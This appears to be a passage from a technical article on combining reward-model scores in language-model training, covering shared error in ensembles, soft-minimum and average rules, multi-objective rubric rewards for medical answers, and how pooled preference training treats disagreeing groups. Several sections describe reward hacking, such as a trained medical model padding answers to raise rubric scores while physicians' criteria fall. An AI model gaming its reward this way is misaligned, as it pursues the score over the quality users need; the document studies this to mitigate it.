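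The experiment used the average of the three models as the reward throughout, so it doesn't test aggregation either. A fairer test of the paradox would use the same KL penalty after every kind of DPO training and repeat each run with several seeds. Repeating that test with the minimum of the three models as the reward would also show whether a cautious ensemble can protect a language model whose earlier training left it more prone to reward hacking.

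## Why no exponent removes a shared error

All the members of an ensemble can overrate the same answer, as they did with replies in list format in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. Suppose each member scores an answer h points too high. For a soft minimum with any k,

−(1/k) log(average of e^(−k(r_i + h))) = h − (1/k) log(average of e^(−kr_i))

because the factor e^(−kh) comes out of the average. The combined score is therefore h points too high as well. If the scores are positive and each is c times too high, then

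M_p(cx) = ((c^p x_1^p + ... + c^p x_n^p)/n)^(1/p) = c × M_p(x)

and the same holds for the geometric mean and the minimum. A variance penalty does no better, since adding h to every score leaves the variance unchanged.

Suppose three members give a good answer 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8. A worse answer deserves 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, but each member adds 1.5 points for its list format, so it gets 2.7, 2.5 and 2.3. The worse answer scores half a point higher under the average, the minimum and every soft minimum.

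Members can share an error without making identical mistakes. If they all overstate an answer's score by between 1 and 3 points, a soft minimum can bring the overstatement down toward 1 point but no further, because it removes only the part of the error on which the members differ. The remaining error does damage when it favors some answers over others, since an equal error on every answer wouldn't change the ranking.

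### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the score that member j gives an answer as

r_j = q + b_j + e_j

Here q is the answer's true quality, b_j is the member's constant offset for the prompt, and e_j is an error that varies from answer to answer. The offsets don't affect which answer has the highest average. The error e_j consists of a part c that all members share and an individual part u_j.

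In the simplest case, every member's error has variance σ², any two members' errors have correlation ρ, and the parts are independent. The shared part then has variance ρσ² and each individual part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging J members divides only the individual variance by J:

variance of the averaged error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J

An ensemble with fully independent errors would reach the same variance with

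J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

members, which is the effective size of the ensemble. With ρ = 0.5, five members count as 1.67, ten as 1.82 and a hundred as 1.98. No number of members counts as more than 1/ρ, which is 2.

Correlations of roughly this size occur in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority opinion of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five of them would have been equivalent to 1.96. The majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so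 some of the shared errors may be defensible readings that a minority of people hold.

### Disagreement measures only the individual part

The usual measure of disagreement is the variance among the members' scores. It doesn't depend on q or c, because they appear equally in every score. If the members also have the same offset, the expected disagreement is

(1 − ρ)σ² × (J − 1)/J

For five members with σ² = 1, this gives:

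| Correlation ρ | Variance of the averaged error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Each row adds up to 1 because disagreement is exactly the part of the error that averaging removes. Among ensembles whose individual members are equally accurate, the one whose members agree most has the least reliable average.

This also limits what a variance penalty can do. When the errors are normal and have the same variance for every answer, how much the reward models disagree about an answer is statistically independent of the error in their average, so penalizing disagreement only adds noise. The penalty can help when the models are less reliable on some answers than on others, or when large errors are mostly overestimates.

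No other calculation on the scores can reveal the shared error either. Suppose five members all score an answer 8. Its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with every member overrating it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove the general version by adding any amount, which may vary between answers, to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error. All the scores stay the same, so even unlimited scores can't distinguish the two cases. To tell them apart, a developer needs outside information about quality or an assumption about what form the errors take.

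Logic can sometimes reveal a shared error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) asked 15 open-weight models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models both accept both claims, we know they share a mistake even if we don't know which claim is false. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, logic alone can't distinguish their answers from correct agreement. On three datasets, 8 to 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but the check could certify only 2 to 11%.

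Pairing models from different families did little to prevent them from accepting the same false claims. When Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of these joint mistakes, and the rest would occur by chance even if the models' errors were independent.

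If a developer uses a stronger reward model as the standard for measuring shared error, the standard's own mistakes enter every member's measured error and look like a shared error. Independent noise of variance τ² in the standard raises the measured variance of the average by τ² and leaves disagreement unchanged. Afrin and Shihab show that using two standards with independent errors solves this, because the covariance between the errors measured against each contains neither standard's noise. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, one standard with τ² = 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two gave 0.623.

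Real standards may not be independent, or even measure the same thing. Two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. So a developer who measured shared error on open-ended prompts would get very different results depending on which of the two models they used as the standard.

### How search exploits the remaining error

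Suppose an ensemble's average chooses the best of K answers. Let v be the variance of the averaged error, and assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. For any λ > 0, e^(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(λ × error) over the K answers, and the expected value of that sum is at most K × e^(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms gives

expected largest error ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

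The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives the bound

expected largest error ≤ √(2v log K)

Apart from the constant offset, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most this amount on average. The expected loss of quality, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most twice that amount, because a worse answer can win only if its error exceeds the better answer's error by at least the difference in quality.

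With σ² = 1, the bound on the overstatement is:

| Ensemble | v | K = 10 | K = 1,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, ρ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.66 | 2.35 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.66 | 2.88 | 4.07 |
| Unlimited members, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.52 | 2.63 | 3.72 |

The bound keeps growing slowly as K increases. At ρ = 0.5, going from five members to an unlimited number lowers it by only 9%.

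The variance alone doesn't justify the assumption about large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) distinguishes errors with light tails, where extreme values are very rare, from errors with heavy tails. If light-tailed errors are independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then selecting for ever higher scores yields ever higher quality. Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous because the search can select an answer on the strength of one enormous error, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that a KL penalty doesn't prevent the damage. The measured variance can also become too low once reinforcement learning moves the language model toward unfamiliar answers.

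Afrin and Shihab also audited real reward models. In one audit, a single reward model or an ensemble of four from three model families chose among 32 answers, with a separate reward model standing in for true quality:

| Language model | Members | Effective size | Overstatement | Lost quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
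| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

The ensemble reduced the overstatement by 33% and 46%, but reduced the lost quality by only 10% and 16%. The scores became more accurate without leading to much better choices. The audit compared one model with one group of four, so part of the gain may come from which models were added. Noise in the stand-in for quality may also have made the errors look more shared than they were.

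Another audit avoided that noise by using GSM8K, where a program can check the answers. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and 44 problems had at least one correct answer. The best single reward model picked a correct answer for 9 problems, the average of all five for 12, and the minimum for 13. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average also gave 13. A difference of one problem is no evidence that the minimum is better, and the test was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either rule. But each rule missed at least 31 of the 44 problems it could have got right.

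### The minimum and the average with normal errors

If the errors are independent, averaging reduces them much more than taking the minimum does. The lowest of five independent standard normal values has a mean of −1.16 and a variance of about 0.45 (Kschischang, 2019, *Order Statistics*), while the average of the five has a variance of only 0.20. The minimum of five members is therefore about as noisy as the average of 2.2. The minimum's downward shift is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but the extra variance does. If one answer is better than another by σ, the standard deviation of a single member's error, the average ranks them correctly about 94% of the time and the minimum about 85%.

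A shared error adds the same amount to the average, the median and the minimum, so it makes them more alike. For five members with σ² = 1, the variance of the combined error is:

| Correlation ρ | Average | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The choice of exponent thus matters least when the shared error is largest. This may be one reason the rules performed so similarly in the GSM8K audit.

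The minimum's disadvantage also depends on how the errors are distributed. When five errors are drawn uniformly between two fixed limits, Kschischang's figures imply that the minimum's variance is only about 1.2 times the average's, because no single error can fall far below the rest.

### When a low exponent helps

The minimum works best when large overestimates are rare and members make them independently. Suppose each of five members scores 19 out of 20 answers correctly and overrates the remaining one by 10 points. At least three members will overrate the same answer about once in 1,000 answers, making its average score at least 6 points too high and its median score 10 points too high. The minimum is too high only when all five members overrate the same answer, which happens about once in 3.2 million answers.

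If the same members instead underrated one answer in 20, the minimum would be too low for 23% of answers. This may do little harm in a large search, because other good answers remain. It does more harm when good answers are rare, as in the GSM8K audit, where the language model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt.

Hahami and colleagues discuss a less extreme case, in which eight of ten members score a suspect answer high and two score it low. If the eight give it 3, the two give it −2, and all ten give an ordinary answer 1, the suspect answer has the higher average, 2 compared with 1. The minimum ranks the ordinary answer higher, as does a soft minimum with k above about 0.38. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the two low scores reflect a real flaw. Hahami and colleagues consider the minimum suitable when a reward model could be arbitrarily wrong, but point out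 that it ignores everything except the lowest score.

### Whether one accurate member is enough

Coste and colleagues' argument for the minimum relies on at least one member not overestimating the answer. The minimum protects a search only if this holds for every answer the search might choose.

Suppose each of five members overestimates half of all answers. If their errors are independent, all five overestimate one answer in 32. If the errors are normal with ρ = 0.5, the proportion rises to one in six. Each error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u_j, which have equal variance when ρ = 0.5. All five errors are positive exactly when −c is the smallest of the six numbers −c, u_1, ..., u_5, and each of the six is equally likely to be the smallest. With 20 members, the proportion is one in 21 when ρ = 0.5, compared with about one in a million when errors are independent. A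 search through 1,000 answers using five members with ρ = 0.5 would meet about 167 that every member overestimates, and it would tend to favor them.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the correlations between pairs of members don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three members are each wrong half the time, and the correlation between every pair is zero. The three are never all wrong at once if the number of wrong members is always even, but they are all wrong a quarter of the time if that number is always odd.

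Chen also tested 67 language models on math problems from MATH-500. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from their pairwise correlations. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and the failures were wrong answers rather than inflated scores. Still, the result is a reason to expect the members of a large ensemble to fail together more often than their correlations suggest.

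The minimum can choose badly even when one member is always right. Suppose one of five members makes no errors and the other four have independent normal errors with variance σ². The minimum then never overestimates an answer, but in 15 cases out of 16 at least one of the other members gives a lower score, which replaces the correct one. The minimum therefore loses most of the accurate member's information about which answer is better. The variance of its error is about 0.45σ², compared with 0.16σ² for the average.

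### What more members can achieve

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives a theorem on what happens as an ensemble grows. It assumes that all rewards lie within fixed limits and that each of the n members comes independently from the same distribution of training runs. Let r̄ be the average reward over all possible runs, and let π be the best policy for the ensemble's average reward under a KL penalty. As n grows, π's true reward approaches that of the best policy for r̄, and the expected gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. Quadrupling the ensemble therefore halves the bound on the gap.

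If the errors cancel out across training runs, r̄ is the true reward and the language model becomes as good as one trained on it directly. But if the runs share a bias, r̄ contains that bias, and adding members only brings the language model closer to the best policy for that biased reward.

A developer can't tell from the theorem how many members are enough. Its bound includes a constant that can be as large as e^(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest absolute reward and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. With M = 1 and λ = 0.1, this is nearly 5 billion.

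Shared errors have a similar exponential effect on the policy, which is large when the KL penalty is weak. If every member overrates an answer by h, the best policy makes that answer e^(h/λ) times as likely as it should be, relative to an answer with a correct score. For h = 1, the factor is 2.7 with λ = 1 and about 22,000 with λ = 0.1. It is the same for every soft minimum, because each one also overrates the answer by h.

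The theorem covers only the average. For a soft minimum, we can use the fact that it equals a variance penalty when rewards are normally distributed. If an answer has a shared error of h and normal individual errors with variance s², the combined score approaches

true reward + h − ks²/2

as the ensemble grows. With no shared error, a soft minimum still penalizes answers on which training runs differ, however many members the ensemble has. It can therefore reject a better answer in favor of one that the members score more consistently. With a shared error, the penalty can offset h only if s² is also larger for the overrated answers. That is plausible for strange answers unlike anything in the training data, where reward models may be both biased and inconsistent. It is less plausible for a habit such as writing in lists, which every member learned to reward from the same comparisons.

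## Several objectives for one answer

When scores measure different objectives, an average can hide a failure on one of them. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever, and three scores measure an answer's clarity, its tone and whether it explains when to seek emergency care. Each score is in standard deviations above or below a typical answer. Answer A scores 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5, because it is well written but leaves out the emergency advice. Answer B scores 0.5 on all three, so it has the same average as Answer A.

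Training can exploit this kind of compensation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Another language model judged each answer against a rubric, a checklist of criteria, one criterion at a time, and the reward was a weighted sum of the verdicts. The trained model's score on criteria of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria. Under a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much to the reward as the right decision about urgency, and is much easier to produce. Length alone doesn't explain the fall, since a variant with 42%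 shorter answers scored only 27.1 on the physicians' criteria.

### From several rewards to one training signal

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers, and GRPO turns their rewards into a training signal called the advantage:

advantage = (answer's total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

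Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. With several rewards, the total is usually their plain sum.

Summing the rewards before standardizing them loses information. Suppose a group has two answers, each with two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails both and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other answer passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed GDPO, which standardizes each reward within the group before adding them up. The advantages in the second case then become −1.41 and 1.41. Finally, GDPO standardizes the advantages across all the prompts in a batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

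In the GDPO paper's tests, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO to solve mathematical problems in at most 4,000 tokens scored 29.4% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 23.1% for GRPO. It exceeded the length limit in 6.5% of answers, versus 10.8% for GRPO.

GDPO still adds the standardized rewards, so a high reward can still make up for a low one. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers whose first rewards are 1, 1 and 0 and whose second rewards are 0, 0 and 1. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero because their totals are equal. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would distinguish them, but it also gives all three zero, because the standardized rewards are opposites and cancel when added.

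Standardization can also magnify noise. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured the gap between a judge's average scores for answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't. They used the true labels to rescale every criterion so that the gaps were equal. This lowered the share of groups that the average ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because stretching a criterion with a small gap also stretches its errors. GDPO divides by the standard deviation rather than this gap, but it can also enlarge differences that are mostly noise.

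### A soft minimum instead of the average

RVPO, which Montero and colleagues developed at Apple, keeps both of GDPO's standardization steps but combines the rewards with a soft minimum instead of an average. For the exponentiated rewards, this changes the power mean's exponent from 0 to −k.

The table applies this to the two answers about the fever. The last column shows how much of a small improvement in A's emergency advice carries through to A's combined score:

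| k | Answer A | Answer B | Weight on A's missing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 91% |
| 2 | −0.95 | 0.50 | 99.5% |
| ∞ (minimum) | −1.50 | 0.50 | 100% |

Standardization makes the score for failing a criterion depend on how many other answers in the group also fail it. If 15 of 16 answers meet a criterion, the one that fails gets −3.75. If only one meets it, the 15 that fail get −0.25 each. If all 16 fail, the criterion gives no signal. The soft minimum therefore gives most weight to the criterion on which an answer falls furthest below the others in its group, which need not be its most serious fault.

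### Experiments with medical rubrics

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical prompts. Each prompt had 5 to 17 criteria, which GPT-4o mini judged as met or not met. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt. Over 300 training steps, k rose from 0.5 to 2, which gradually gave low scores more weight. Every 50 steps, the researchers tested each model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with their own rubrics.

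Each cell in the table has two numbers, both averaged over five training runs with different seeds. The first is the best of a run's six test results, and the second is the result at the end of training.

| Training signal | 3B: best, final | 7B: best, final | 14B: best, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.254, 0.217 |
| Minimum | 0.180, 0.136 | 0.190, 0.041 | 0.243, 0.157 |
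| Average (GDPO) | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.207, 0.042 |
| Average minus variance | 0.172, 0.023 | 0.215, 0.160 | 0.222, 0.153 |
| Weighted sum (GRPO) | 0.179, 0.064 | 0.213, 0.035 | 0.232, 0.039 |
| One overall judgment (GRPO) | 0.167, 0.072 | 0.196, 0.160 | 0.242, 0.143 |

The soft minimum helped most late in training, when many of the other runs got much worse. At 14B, the runs using the average had final scores with a mean of 0.042 and a standard deviation of 0.084, which is what four runs at zero and one at 0.21 would produce. The final scores therefore probably depend more on how many runs collapsed than on how good a typical run was.

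With only five runs per cell, some of the differences are uncertain. At 14B, the soft minimum beat the average by roughly three standard errors on the best score and four on the final one. It beat the minimum by less than two standard errors on both. At 7B, the variance penalty did slightly better than the soft minimum.

The advantage was also smaller or absent on other tasks. In tool calling, with one reward for correct calls and one for format, the soft minimum helped the model learn the format sooner. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the same final accuracy, 71.9%, with the soft minimum and the average. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 80.4% with the soft minimum, 80.7% with the average and 81.4% with the variance penalty. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, the 14B model's best score was 38.4% with the soft minimum, 39.4% with the average and 41.4%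 with the variance penalty. The soft minimum had the highest final score, but each method had only one run, and a difference of three percentage points is about six questions.

### The choice of k

Montero and colleagues chose k from single runs of the 7B model on HealthBench itself. These are the results for constant values:

| k | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.198 | 0.026 |
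| 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| ∞ (minimum) | 0.191 | 0.000 |

The scores rise and fall without a clear pattern. Letting k rise from 0.5 to 2 gave 0.230 and 0.204, the highest final score in the sweep, while letting it rise from 1 to 2 gave 0.143 and 0.000. Such a small change in the schedule seems unlikely to matter so much. Final scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.04 even for the chosen schedule, and by more for the minimum, so much of the difference between schedules may be chance. When the researchers repeated the chosen schedule with five seeds, its averages were lower, at 0.214 and 0.152, as expected after picking the best of many noisy results.

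The repeated runs compare only three settings of the exponent on the exponentiated rewards: 0, one that falls from −0.5 to −2, and −∞. They support giving low scores some extra weight on this task, but they don't show which exponent is best. Montero and colleagues acknowledge that an exponent that works here might fail with a different number of rewards or answers per group.

Weighting rewards after standardizing them is a simpler change that may achieve some of the same benefit. The medical rubrics give essential criteria more weight than optional ones, but multiplying a reward by its weight before standardizing it has no effect, because the standard deviation scales by the same factor. When Montero and colleagues applied the weights to GDPO's rewards after standardization, the 7B model's final score rose from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly above the soft minimum's 0.204. These were also single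 runs.

### An unreliable criterion

A criterion can also score low because its judge is unreliable. Montero and colleagues tested this with the 3B model by corrupting the verdicts on one criterion, again with five seeds. The table shows how much weight this criterion received, where 1 is an equal share:

| Verdicts on the criterion | Soft minimum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.01 | 0.92 |
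| Symmetric noise at a rate of 25% | 1.12 | 1.70 |
| Symmetric noise at a rate of 50% | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| A quarter of passes changed to fails | 1.06 | 1.17 |

The minimum gave the least informative verdicts more than twice the weight they should have had. The soft minimum was much less affected, although it can't detect noise either. The minimum has the same weakness when scores in an ensemble are noisy.

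The corruption had no detectable effect on the quality of the trained models, whose HealthBench scores changed by at most 0.008. But the noise was independent for each answer, so the language model had no consistent error to exploit. A consistent error could do more harm. For example, if a judge always failed answers without a disclaimer, a soft minimum would push the model to add disclaimers.

### Requirements and preferences

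A low exponent helps more when success requires meeting every objective, as it often does in drug design. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to modify molecules so that some properties improve and others stay within limits. The starting model succeeded 33.7% of the time. Training with GRPO on the ordinary average of the property scores lowered this to 24.2%, while training on the geometric mean raised it to 39.7%. With GDPO's standardization, the average gave 9.5% and a soft minimum 37.3%. These gains are much larger than those on the medical rubrics, but a molecule counted as a success only if several properties were right at once, which favors rules that penalize a single failure.

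HealthBench's total is itself a weighted sum, so a high score can hide a serious omission. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an experiment in which the total rose while physicians judged the decisions to be worse. RVPO's higher totals are encouraging, but they don't establish that its medical advice is safer.

Developers who know which objectives are essential can make them conditions for the reward instead of relying on an exponent. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that drops to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Liu and colleagues made correctness a condition for earning the length reward. Under GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Halving the weight of the length reward, by contrast, hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter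 model exceeded the limit. A soft minimum needs extra weights to single out an essential objective.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tests a middle course, which groups the criteria into two to five parts of a consultation and rewards a part only if everything in it is right. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8. Giving partial credit within each part did about as well, at 36.3, so strictness was probably not the main reason for the improvement. All these scores were well below the untrained model's 54.1. The scores for the parts are still added together, so the model can gain by writing more.

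### When one objective is easier to improve

Changing the formula may not be enough if the language model finds one objective much easier than another. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a condition for when an objective improves. If s is the combined score and r_m the reward for objective m, a small training step of size η changes the expected reward by approximately

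η × covariance of r_m and s

where the covariance is taken over the model's own answers to a prompt and then averaged over prompts. An objective gets worse if answers with high combined scores tend to do badly on it. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a correct answer with a style score of 0 and an incorrect one with a style score of 2. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the sum favors the incorrect answer by 2 to 1, so training lowers accuracy.

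Lu and Jiang compared nine existing methods for combining objectives, including smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which concentrates on the objective furthest from its target. They trained small models to solve mathematical problems correctly, briefly and clearly. On two Qwen2.5 models, accuracy fell at least 10 percentage points from its peak under every method except one, under which the models barely learned. With the same procedure, most methods improved a Qwen3 model on all three objectives. The choice of language model can therefore matter more than the choice between an average and a softer form of the minimum.

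### Choosing an answer when raters disagree

A soft minimum can also be used without training, to choose among answers that a language model has already written. For each answer, *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes the soft minimum of several people's ratings and the risk premium, which is the average rating minus the soft minimum. The premium is zero when all raters agree and grows with their disagreement.

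Suppose three people rate one answer 9, 9 and 6 and another 7, 7 and 7. With k = 1, the soft minimum is 7.004 for the first answer and 7 for the second, so the first wins narrowly. But its risk premium is 1.0. DARC offers two ways to take this into account:

- A cap excludes answers whose premium is above a set limit. With a limit of 0.5, the second answer wins.
- A tie-break considers all answers whose soft minimum is close to the best and picks the one with the least disagreement. If "close" means within 0.1, the second answer wins here too.

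Zou and colleagues tested these rules on MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts, and had separate raters evaluate the chosen answers:

| Rule | Average rating | Average on the worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 7.56 | 6.73 |
| Soft minimum | 7.84 | 7.36 |
| Soft minimum with a cap | 7.83 | 7.46 |
| Soft minimum with a tie-break | 8.08 | 7.62 |

The tie-break improved the average rating by 0.13 on the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement and by 1.04 on the fifth with the most. This cautious rule probably gets a higher average than a rule that maximizes the estimated average because the estimates are noisy. Zou and colleagues show that an answer's true average is harder to estimate when its ratings vary more, so a controversial answer with a high estimate is more likely to have a lower true average than estimated. The improvement may therefore come partly from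 correcting estimation errors and not only from protecting dissatisfied raters.

Developers rarely have several human ratings for every candidate answer. As a substitute, Zou and colleagues reword each answer in several ways and measure how much a reward model's score changes. The rank correlation between this measure and human disagreement was 0.65, but it fell to 0.41 after they controlled for the answer's length and average reward. Using the measure, they found 64 of the 100 most controversial prompts in a set of 500. It can help developers find prompts that need more human ratings, but a score may change with the wording because the reward model is faulty rather than because people disagree.

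## Training one model for several groups of people

A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons has already chosen a way to combine their preferences, even without setting an exponent. The rule implicit in the training formula is not a power mean.

### What pooling does to disagreement

The Borda score of an answer is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. It comes from a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. Halpern and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda scores, provided that comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give each answer any score. At the best fit, every answer y satisfies

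average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y preferred to z)

where both averages run over the alternatives z, and σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side is larger for answers with higher rewards, so the two orders must match.

Suppose 60% of people rank answer A above B and B above C, while 40% rank B above C and C above A. C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B, and everyone always chooses the answer they prefer. The table shows how often each answer wins and the reward it gets from training, with A's reward set to 0:

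| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% | −1.24 |

B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A. The reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, training on these rewards multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by about 21, even though the gap between the rewards is small.

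Without C, A would have the higher reward. B's reward is higher only because B beats C, its own bad paraphrase, every time. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the reward can depend on how many near-copies of each answer are in the comparison data.

Some developers reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before training. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of pairs they win. A then comes first because it beats both B and C. Reducing the votes this way looks like routine data cleaning, but it can change which group's preferred answer ranks first.

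A reasonable defense of the Borda rule is that it favors answers most people find acceptable over answers that please a narrow majority and annoy everyone else. The usual criticism is that it also favors bland answers over distinctive ones.

### A repair that keeps the average as the goal

Neither rule tracks average utility, because neither properly accounts for how much people care. Aouad and colleagues show that pooled training even discounts strong preferences. When the differences between answers' features are normally distributed, the reward model learns an average of people's preferences, weighting each person by the average variance of their choices. For someone who chooses an option with probability q, that variance is q(1 − q). It is 0.25 for a person who chooses each of two options half the time and about 0.01 for one who chooses the same option 99% of the time.

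In the earlier example where 70% of users gain 1 point and 30% lose 10, about 51.2% of choices favor the change, so pooled training gives it a positive score. The share would still be about 51.2% if the loss were 1,000 points. Pooled comparisons therefore don't determine average utility in general, so any method that recovers it from them needs an extra assumption.

The sign estimator, which Aouad and colleagues proposed in October 2025, assumes that people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning each is as common as its opposite. Under this assumption, the majority always prefers the option with the higher average utility. If t is the average utility difference between two options and e is one person's deviation from it, that person chooses the first option with probability σ(t + e). When t = 0, opposite deviations cancel because σ(e) + σ(−e) = 1, so the vote splits evenly.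 Raising t raises everyone's probability of choosing the first option, so a positive t gives that option a majority.

The sign estimator uses this fact by selecting rewards that agree with the most individual choices. It ignores the size of each predicted majority, which is the part that disagreement distorts.

Suppose every user gains 1 point of utility from each extra unit of correctness. Half of users gain 3 points from each extra unit of warmth and half lose 1, so the average gain from warmth is also 1. When two answers differ only by one unit of correctness, users choose the more correct one 73% of the time. When they differ only by one unit of warmth, users choose the warmer one 61% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these two comparisons gives correctness a weight of 1 but warmth a weight of only 0.45. It therefore gives a lower score to an answer with two more units of warmth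 and one less of correctness, even though that answer is better by 1 point on average. Users choose that answer about 52% of the time, so the sign estimator would correctly rank it higher.

Close votes like this one are informative, but it takes many comparisons to tell 52% from 50%. Aouad and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. Counting agreements exactly is also computationally hard, so they replace the count with a smooth curve and make it steeper during training.

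The sign estimator was tested on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o mini estimated each simulated person's preferences over 43,834 pairs of answers. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the learned preferences and the true average was 63° for standard training and 41° for the sign estimator. The share of pairs on which the learned preferences and the true average favored different answers fell from roughly 13% to less than 8%. The simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can help without it. But 41° is a large error, and the utilities treated as true were derived from a language model's choice probabilities, so they reflect how consistently the model chose an answer rather than how much the choice mattered to the person.

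A minority with strong preferences is most at risk here, unless an equally strong minority wants the opposite. In the example with the 10-point loss, the deviations aren't symmetric, and the sign estimator follows the 51.2% majority, as standard training does.

### Protecting the worst-off group

An early attempt to use a different welfare function came from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They began with what they called an impossibility result for single reward models. If group u makes up a share η of the annotators, the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward and those of the group's own reward is at least

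ε(1 − η)/(4D)

where D limits the size of the answers' features and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With only two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. The bound for a group with 20% of the annotators is then four times as large as for the group with 80%. A second bound shows that a language model trained on the pooled reward must fall short of what is best for the group.

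The result shows that pooling hurts small groups most, but the word "impossibility" can mislead, because no single language model can be ideal for two groups that want opposite things, however many reward models the developer trains. Separate reward models only let the developer choose the compromise between the groups.

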